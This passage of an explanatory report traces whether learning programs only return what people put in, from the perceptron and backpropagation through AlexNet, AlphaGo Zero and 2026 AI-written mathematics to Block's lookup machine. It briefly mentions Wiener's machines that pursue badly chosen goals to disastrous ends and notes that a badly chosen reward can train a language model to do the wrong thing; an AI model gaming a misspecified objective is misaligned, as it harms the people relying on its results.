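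In the simplest version of 1958, a node gained strength whenever it was active. The method that textbooks now call the perceptron rule came soon afterwards and changes the weights only after a mistake. If *t* is the correct output (1 or 0), *y* the node's output and *x* an input, each weight changes by

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (*t* − *y*) × *x*.

Suppose a single node is used to decide whether a patient needs a spinal-fluid test. Its inputs are three yes-or-no signs: fever, stiff neck and cough. The weights start at 0, there is no bias, and the node outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above 0.

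| Patient | Fever, stiff neck, cough | Correct output | Sum | Node's output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 0 |

The node gets all three patients wrong on the first pass. It should have fired for patient A, so the rule adds A's inputs to the weights. It should not have fired for B, so the rule subtracts B's inputs. It should have fired for C, so the rule adds C's inputs. On the second pass the sums are 2, 0 and 2, and all three answers are right, so the weights stop changing. The node now orders the test for anyone with a stiff neck, and the other signs don't affect its output.

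A doctor could have written that rule for MYCIN, so the second premise looks right for this example. Three patients are far too few to justify the rule, and a fourth might contradict it. If some set of weights would classify every example correctly, the perceptron learning rule finds one after a finite number of corrections, but no such set exists for some simple distinctions.

### Rules from examples

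Researchers who built expert systems had a more pressing reason to want learning. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, judged that after nearly ten years of knowledge engineering, ten systems at most were earning money. He blamed Feigenbaum's bottleneck, the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts into programs. Tests at his Edinburgh laboratory had found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words. Yet experts train apprentices successfully, mostly by showing them well-chosen examples, and Michie proposed training computers the same way.

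His main evidence was a University of Illinois project on soybean diseases. *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980, reprinted 1999) compared two ways of building a diagnostic program. In one, researchers wrote rules with the help of a plant pathologist. In the other, an algorithm searched descriptions of diseased plants, labelled with the correct diagnoses, for if-then rules that separated the diseases. The researchers then tested both sets of rules on plants the algorithm had not seen. The surviving accounts describe two versions of the test.

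| Account | Training cases | Test cases | Experts' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, on the 1976 run | 307 | 376 | 83%, then 93% after revision | over 99% |
| Michalski and colleagues | a few hundred | 340 | 71.8% | 97.6% |

The second row comes from *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) and counts how often the program's first choice was correct. The program could also suggest alternatives. If a case counts as correct when the right disease appears anywhere among the suggestions, the experts' rules score 96.9% and the induced rules 100%, so the experts' rules usually included the right answer but ranked it less well than the induced rules did. According to Michie, the pathologist in the 1976 run, Barry Jacobsen, worked hard to improve his rules, reached 93%, and then adopted the computer's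 rules for his own reference.

This is the closest example in the history to what the second premise describes. The computer used examples instead of interviews to produce a list of if-then rules that an expert could read and use. People had chosen the descriptions of the plants (35 in the 1976 run), and pathologists had made the diagnoses in the training set. The computer was extracting a skill the experts already had, but its rules worked better than the experts' own account of that skill.

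Even here the rules were not quite what an expert would have written. Michalski and colleagues print an induced rule for purple seed stain that accepts either of two sets of conditions. The shorter set requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of purple, though that may be enough to distinguish the disease from the 16 others in the study.

Induced rules also depend on the sample. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passed on an analysis by Marion Edwards, who had tried to reproduce the results for the experts' rules using a copy of the data in a public repository. She could not, and concluded that the copy was not the data from the original study. For one leaf disease, phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule called for normal or heavier rainfall and the induced rule for normal or lighter rainfall. In the public data, four of the ten cases had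 light rain and none had heavy rain, which fit the induced rule. In another set of cases, which Michalski's group sent her, eight of 17 had heavy rain and none had light, which fit the experts' rule. Edwards could not tell which was right, and the algorithm had no knowledge of plants that it could use to check its sample.

Ross Quinlan's ID3 took examples of the same kind and built a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to a verdict. Michie reports that for the chess problem of deciding whether one side must soon lose its knight, ID3 turned 715 positions into a tree of 84 tests in 34 seconds, and that the tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write in months. Quinlan had first worked out 49 features for the positions by hand. A chess master who saw the tree could not understand it.

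In all these systems, people decided how to describe the world to the computer. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) note that rule-learning programs and neural networks both generally needed examples that someone had already classified and described as lists of features.

### Backpropagation and the hidden layer

A network can learn its own features only if training adjusts the weights that lead into its hidden nodes. The perceptron rule cannot do this because it needs the correct output of each node it corrects. The training examples give the correct output only for the whole network, not for its hidden nodes.

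Backpropagation solves this problem by calculating how much each hidden node contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, though others had worked out versions of it earlier. For example, suppose a network has one input, *x* = 1, two hidden nodes, one output node and no biases. The weights from the input to the hidden nodes are 0.5 and 1, the weights from the hidden nodes to the output are 1 and 0.5, and the correct answer is 2. The sums are all positive, so the common activation function from the start of the report leaves them all unchanged.

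1. **Run the network forwards.** The hidden nodes output 0.5 and 1. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, and the loss is (1 − 2)² = 1.
2. **Find the slope at the output.** It is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2.
3. **Find the slopes of the output weights.** Multiply −2 by what each hidden node sent, which gives −2 × 0.5 = −1 and −2 × 1 = −2.
4. **Send the slope back to the hidden nodes.** Multiply −2 by each output weight, which gives −2 × 1 = −2 and −2 × 0.5 = −1. These numbers replace the missing correct answers. They measure how the loss would change if each hidden node's output rose.
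5. **Find the slopes of the input weights.** Multiply the hidden nodes' slopes by the input, 1, which gives −2 and −1.
6. **Move every weight against its slope.** With steps of 0.1 times the slope, the output weights become 1.1 and 0.7 and the input weights 0.7 and 1.1.

The hidden nodes now output 0.7 and 1.1, so the network outputs 0.7 × 1.1 + 1.1 × 0.7 = 1.54 and the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.21. Rumelhart and his colleagues used a smooth, S-shaped activation function, which adds one multiplication at each node.

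This method differs from the perceptron rule in step 5. In a network with many inputs, changing the weights into a hidden node changes what the node responds to, so training alters the features as well as their importance. In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. After training, some hidden nodes distinguished people by nationality, others by generation and others by branch of the family, although the input identified each person only by an arbitrary label.

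*Connectionist ideas and algorithms*, an introduction to the field, describes a network's knowledge as encoded in its weights, which is also how the sceptic sees it. But it also lists the automatic learning of internal representations as a defining feature of these networks. The earlier history has no equivalent, although Samuel had wanted this ability and could not achieve it.

### Learning to read aloud

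In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used backpropagation to train a network to pronounce English, a task people had already programmed by hand. Digital Equipment Corporation's speech synthesizer, DECtalk, looked up each word in a dictionary and, if the word was missing, applied letter-to-sound rules that specialists had taken years to develop. English needs many such rules, with exceptions such as "have," which doesn't rhyme with "gave."

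Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network, NETtalk, took seven letters at a time as input and predicted the sound of the middle one. It had 203 inputs, 80 hidden nodes and 26 output nodes, with about 18,600 weights. They trained it on about a thousand words of a child's recorded speech, with the correct sounds written out. It got about 95% of the sounds right in that text, and 78% in another passage from the same child that was not in the training data.

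They also trained the network on a list of 1,000 common words. It reached 82% without hidden nodes and 98% with 120. Because these scores are for the training words, they show that extra nodes helped the network fit its examples, but not how much of this was memory. The larger network then scored 77% on a dictionary of some 20,000 words, and 90% after five training passes through the whole dictionary, which was still less accurate than DECtalk. If errors were independent, a network that got 90% of letters right would pronounce a six-letter word entirely correctly only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

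Training NETtalk took far less time than writing DECtalk's rules, so learning could save a lot of labour. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed the network's hidden nodes, they found that the patterns of activity separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had labelled the letters that way. But the designers had lined up each letter with its sound by hand, described the sounds in phoneticians' terms, and used DECtalk itself to turn the network's output into speech.

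### Features for photographs

In computer vision, people kept designing features for another 25 years. SIFT, a widely used method, divides a small patch of an image into 16 squares and measures how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each square. This gives 128 numbers that describe the patch. A learning algorithm then weighed these descriptions to decide what the picture showed. As in Samuel's program, people supplied the features and the computer found the weights.

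ImageNet, an annual competition, tested systems on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Each system could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that the right category was not among them. In 2012 the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the winning network, now known as AlexNet, which started from the raw pixels and had an error rate of 15.3%.

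AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights, with about 650,000 nodes and 60 million parameters, more than 3,000 times as many parameters as NETtalk. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five or six days on two graphics processors. The first layer learned to detect edges at various angles and patches of colour. Its edge detectors resembled those engineers had been designing by hand, but the deeper layers learned features that nobody had specified.

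The comparison with the runner-up was not a controlled experiment, because the two systems differed in more than their features. The winning score also came from averaging seven networks, some of which had trained on extra photographs. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, still about eight points lower than the runner-up's. The number of parameters was not the whole explanation, because when Krizhevsky and his colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, each of which held no more than 1% of the parameters, the error rate on first guesses rose by about two points. Since the network had 50 parameters for every photograph, they also had to keep it from memorizing the photographs, which they did by showing it shifted and mirrored copies and switching off random nodes during training.

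### What people still supply

Language models in 2026 take this shift further. Developers choose the architecture, usually some form of transformer (a network design that lets each piece of text draw on the pieces before it). They also choose the loss and the pre-training text, but nobody lists the features of a good contract or a valid proof. Later, developers choose example answers and the rewards that reinforcement learning uses to make some kinds of answer more likely. Other models now write some of the examples and grade some of the answers, but people decide when to use them and for what.

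A sceptic can fairly say that people set the goals throughout this history, and their choices still have large effects. One sign in Samuel's formula determined whether his program learned to win or to lose, and a badly chosen reward can similarly train a language model to do the wrong thing.

The claim that training produces "the same kind" of knowledge holds up less well. It is accurate for the soybean rules and partly accurate for Samuel's weights, because people had already chosen the terms in which the computer could express what it found. AlexNet learned its terms in training. Its knowledge was not a set of rules that someone could have written down with more patience. Experts had spent years trying to write better features, and theirs performed worse. AlexNet still wasn't generally intelligent, since it could only sort photographs.

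| System | What people supplied | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN (1970s), for comparison | Rules, certainty factors and inference engine | Nothing |
| Samuel's checkers program (1959) | Rules of the game, look-ahead, 38 features, value of pieces | Choice of 16 features, with their signs and weights |
| Perceptron (1958) | Number of nodes, random wiring, examples | Weights on features that stayed fixed |
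| Soybean rules (1976–1980) | Descriptions of the plants, pathologists' diagnoses | If-then rules |
| ID3 on a chess ending (1983) | 49 features, 715 classified positions | A decision tree of 84 tests |
| NETtalk (1987) | Network layout, phonetic code, letters matched to sounds | About 18,600 weights, including those of the hidden features |
| AlexNet (2012) | Network layout, loss, 1.2 million labelled photographs | About 60 million parameters, and with them all the visual features |
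| Language model (2026) | Architecture, loss, choice of text, example answers, rewards | All the weights, and with them the internal features for every task |

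## Does a learning program return only what people put into it?

AlexNet learned its own visual features, but from 1.2 million photographs that people had taken and labelled. A defender of the second premise can therefore say that a learning program still only returns, in a different form, what people gave it. This objection is older than the electronic computer.

### Lovelace's objection

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer meant to carry out any calculation. He never finished it. In notes on the design published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She thought its job was to help people use what they already knew.

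Lovelace thought the engine could calculate answers that nobody yet knew. Her notes gave steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and the engine could use the same steps to continue past the last number anyone had worked out. She also mentioned several astronomers' calculations of about 295 quantities that describe disturbances in the Moon's orbit. The astronomers disagreed about the sign of 14 of them, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. The engine would remove calculation errors like these. But she denied that it could find a mathematical relation when nobody had supplied a procedure for finding it.

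### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replied that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only", and that she had little reason to expect more from the machines of her day. He also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what to expect. People who think machines cannot surprise us, he argued, assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

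Turing wrote a program for the computer at Manchester that used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to study its output and predict the result for a new number. This shows that an observer can be unable to predict the output of a short hand-written program. It is weak evidence of originality, because a hard-to-predict number may not be worth knowing.

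Turing's main reply was about learning. He wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he guessed that its program would need about a billion binary digits, half of what he allowed for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits,

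provided they took no days off and threw nothing away. That is 3,000 person-years. Cyc had taken about 2,000 by 2023, and its makers still found its knowledge too narrow in places.

Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again, a process like evolution but faster. Turing noted that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow. A signal that can only mean "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit, so a thousand of them give the pupil at most a thousand bits from the teacher. He therefore also wanted the machine to understand orders in some language.

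Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, because a computer's rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed while the rules that learning produces keep changing. In a neural network, backpropagation is the fixed rule, and it changes the weights. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, and he thought this made it seem strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

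He also asked whether a machine could be "super-critical". In an atomic pile below a certain size, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produced fewer than one new idea on average, while a few minds could turn one idea into a whole theory. Suppose each idea leads to *r* others. If *r* is below 1, the total is

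1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*),

which gives 10 ideas for *r* = 0.9 and 100 for *r* = 0.99. At *r* = 1 or more the total has no limit.

The analogy fits the view that larger networks will differ in kind from smaller ones, since a bigger pile of the same material behaves differently. Turing also thought that complaints about machines' lack of variety were really complaints about their small storage. But he gave no evidence that any machine would become super-critical at any size, and he described passages like this one as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

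### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later, Samuel's checkers program was a working example of the argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the popular belief that a machine can return only what people have put into it. He noted that learning programs could beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The program could consider only a fixed list of factors, but Wiener saw originality in its tactics and in the weights it gave to those factors.

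He accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but he worried that machines would work so fast that people might understand them only after the work was done. A factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for winning could win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

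Samuel's refutation appeared in *Science* four months later and is excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". A machine's apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, Samuel wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

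Samuel also told the journalist Gilbert Burck, who wrote *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) for *Fortune*, that the program beat him because it remembered perfectly and calculated fast, and that it used nothing a person could not have known. He said programs would one day change their own rules and design other machines, but only after someone had shown them how. He acknowledged an apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

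A programmer can choose a machine's goal and still fail to predict what it will do, so Samuel and Wiener were both right about the checkers program. Samuel was right about its aim, because he had fixed the value of the pieces and the program learned how to win them. But he could not have said beforehand what weight a feature would end up with, so Wiener was right about foresight.

Samuel's choice between magic and mechanism is a weaker objection to machine intelligence than he thought. Burck reports that Newell and Simon accepted mechanism, holding that genes program a person at birth and that what the person becomes afterwards depends on how they absorb experience. If they are right, the saying that nothing comes out that has not gone in applies equally to people, so it cannot show that machines lack something people have. Samuel also expected artificial brains to improve only as people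 came to understand thinking better, but neural networks have since improved enormously while researchers still understand only part of what their weights do. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

### Written in, present in the data, or implied

The dispute is hard to settle because "put in" has three meanings:

- Programmers wrote it. Samuel wrote the term for piece advantage, and doctors and programmers wrote MYCIN's rules.
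- It was present in the data. A language model that recites a poem from its training text is returning something a person wrote, though no programmer typed it in as a rule.
- The rules or data implied it, but nobody knew it. The next Bernoulli number was in this position before someone calculated it, and so was the Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85.

If "put in" covers all three, Samuel's saying is true, and one can state it as a theorem. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints a text *x*. If a program *p* prints *x* when it runs on data *d*, then

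K(*x*) ≤ length of *p* + length of *d* + *c*,

where *c* is a small allowance that depends on the programming language. Any random numbers the program uses count as data. In this sense a computer never adds information.

The theorem gives little support to the sceptic's view, though. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi, so those digits contain almost no information on this measure, yet nobody knew most of them until someone ran such a program. A short program can also list every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that proves a given statement. The shortest description of that proof is therefore barely longer than the statement, even if the program would need longer than the age of the universe to reach it. The measure leaves out the work of finding a result, which is what mathematicians get credit for.

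The second premise supports the argument only if it means that training returns nothing beyond what some person already knew. Experiments can test that claim.

### A Go player without human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning partly from the games of strong human players. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned without any human games. DeepMind supplied the rules, including the scoring, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The researchers also designed the network, the search and the training procedure.

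AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating four steps:

1. For each position, the network gave a probability *p* for every move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).
2. A search tried out 1,600 continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that looked promising. The number of times it tried each move gave a better set of probabilities, π.
3. The program played both sides using π until the game ended, and the rules determined the result *z*, either −1 or +1.
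4. Training adjusted the weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.

The loss was

L = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose a position has three possible moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and forecasts a result of 0.2. The search prefers the first move and returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the player goes on to win, so *z* = 1. The loss is 0.64 + 1.29 = 1.93. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 and the forecast to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.25 + 0.92 = 1.17. The improved network then guides the next search to better moves, which gives it better targets to learn from.

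AlphaGo Zero began with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also learned from human games. Because the larger network also trained for much longer, the effect of its extra nodes can't be separated from the effect of the extra training.

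To test the value of human knowledge more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries, and came to prefer some previously unknown variations.

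AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the claim that learning programs return only what people know, even though, as Samuel could have replied, DeepMind chose the goal and the method, and the rules of Go already determine the best moves. The knowledge was neither in the program's text nor in any human data, and some of it was new to the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero had two advantages that most tasks lack, since a computer can simulate millions of games of Go exactly and can always tell who won. A program that drafts contracts has no comparable way to check its results.

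### Sutton's two arguments

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers like to build their own knowledge into programs, he wrote, and this helps at first. In the long run their progress stalls, and search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computation, overtake them. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The view he argued against is close to that of Feigenbaum, who thought that a program's power came from the knowledge it held.

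Sutton's reason was the falling cost of computation. If the cost halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A method that can use all of it gains each time the cost falls, while hand-written knowledge gives a one-time gain. Extra computation can also go into longer search or training, so the argument does not imply that adding nodes is enough by itself.

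The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* that people still put their ingenuity into learning programs, but in different places. For example, people designed image networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which the networks would otherwise have to learn. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, objected that Sutton's best cases were games, where a program can generate all the data it needs. Where data are scarce, built-in knowledge can still make up for the shortage.

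Sutton is doubtful about ever larger language models, although people often cite *The Bitter Lesson* in their defence. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use enormous amounts of computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected them to run into the limits of human text and lose out to systems that learn from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what existing human data can capture. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

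Patel answered that imitation and experience work together, because learning from human text gives a model a starting point from which trial and error can succeed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added that animals do not start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth because of evolution, and he considers pre-training on human text a crude engineering substitute for evolution. Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which meets part of Sutton's demand. Sutton also wants systems that keep learning while they are in use, which a model with frozen weights does not do.

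### New mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test whether language models can go beyond what people know, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but it is easy to mistake a known proof for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the answers were already in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had marked them "open" only because he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not solved any of the problems itself.

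In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which says that among *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. In September the company published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, and formalization and verification took 17.

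On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors", in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), concerns an old puzzle about how many colours it takes to paint a plane so that no two points one unit apart match. Mathematicians knew that seven are enough and, since 2018, that four are not. The answer follows from the definition of distance, which schoolchildren learn, but nobody had worked it out.

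Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By late November about 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

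In late October OpenAI announced three more results, one each in computer science, mathematics and physics. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the outside reviewers for the computer science and physics results. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* (2026) reports that the model produced the computer science proof on 16 October and the mathematics proof on 18 October, and that each had a Lean version a day later. The latest reports gave the following status for the best-known claims.

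| Claim | Computer check | Review by people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes solution (September) | Lean code passes, but does not match the paper | Mathematicians are still trying to follow the proof |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on how hard it is to find approximate solutions (October) | Lean code passes | Hardly anyone understood it at its release |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast any program can solve certain logic problems (October) | Lean version published | A group that includes two of the hypothesis's proposers will check it |
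| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a needle in a small space, in all dimensions (October) | Lean version published | Open to any expert |
| Proof that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically sound (October) | Nothing published | Five physicists hold the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced before they release it |

A Lean check is strong evidence, but only for the statement in the code. People still have to confirm that this statement is the theorem they care about. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found different arguments in the Navier–Stokes code and paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. Understanding the proofs takes longer. Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the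 day after the October release that almost no human had yet understood any of them. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, told him that the paper mentioned earlier works by name without explaining them and read like the writing of someone on psychedelics.

The Lean-checked results are good evidence against the second premise as it applies to language models. If nobody had proved a statement before, its proof cannot have been in the training text. The techniques may have been there, since the model trained on human writing and its papers cite human work. But mathematicians also learn their techniques from other people, and Turing asked who could be sure that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The results also count against Silver and Sutton's prediction, but only in part, because OpenAI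 has not disclosed how it trained the model or how much of that training was trial and error.

These results provide much less evidence about adding nodes. OpenAI has not named the model, and the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so computation per answer clearly mattered. It is also uncertain whether people chose all the questions. Infobae reports that some mathematicians found them so specialized, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspect the model posed them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

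### Whose idea was it?

A proof checker can verify that a result is correct, but not where the idea came from. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies it. If the mathematicians are right, a correct proof that looks original would come partly from unpublished human work. People were also making rapid progress on related problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

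The same question is harder to settle in biology, which has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a research group gives a model its unpublished findings about some enzymes, and the model then describes an enzyme system that no publication mentions. If the findings contain the main idea, the model has returned something people gave it. If they contain only observations, the model may have drawn a conclusion from them that the group had not reached. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only by comparing what the group supplied with what the model produced.

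## Do large networks store examples or find general rules?

The Lean-checked proofs of 2026 were new, so the model that wrote them cannot have copied them from its training text. A sceptic can accept this but still suspect that networks mostly store examples, and that the largest ones look intelligent because they store so many.

### A machine with every reply in store

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only stores conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

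When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It would pass an hour-long version of Turing's conversation test. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its replies, such as a clever pun, belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

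Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is a brilliant player. Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its use of language shows this, so nobody needs to look inside.

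Block wrote that if engineers built a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. His verdict that the lookup machine merely displays its makers' intelligence therefore applies to a neural network only if training has turned the network into something like that machine.

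### Counting what a network can hold

Block knew that his machine was too big to build. He started from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences per conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument required only that the machine be logically possible, but size matters for a claim about real networks.

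Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small language models can store by training them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits a trained model saved in encoding the strings, and added strings until the saving stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the saving levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, close to their general estimate of about 3.6 for models of this type.

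At that rate, a network with a trillion parameters holds 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. The following table compares this with the space a lookup machine would need at one bit per entry, which is far too little to record a reply.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity of a trillion-parameter network | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| One bit for each of Block's sensible twenty-word sentences | 10¹⁵ |
| One bit for each twenty-word string over a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 10⁸⁰ |
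| One bit for each of Block's conversations | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

The first row is an extrapolation, since the models in the random-string test had at most 20 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for another family of small networks, which had to memorize random labels. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that no network can store a complete table of replies, or even of single sentences.

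Networks also lack the space to store all their training text. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of that amount. Even the best compression programs shrink English text only about tenfold.

But a program that can answer any sentence without a table can still be unintelligent. Block's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It searched each sentence for key words and ranked them. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it gave one of its stock replies about fathers. That pattern covers every sentence containing "father". A network with 450 gigabytes of storage could hold a vast number of shallow patterns like this, so we cannot tell by counting alone whether it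 has learned anything deeper.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

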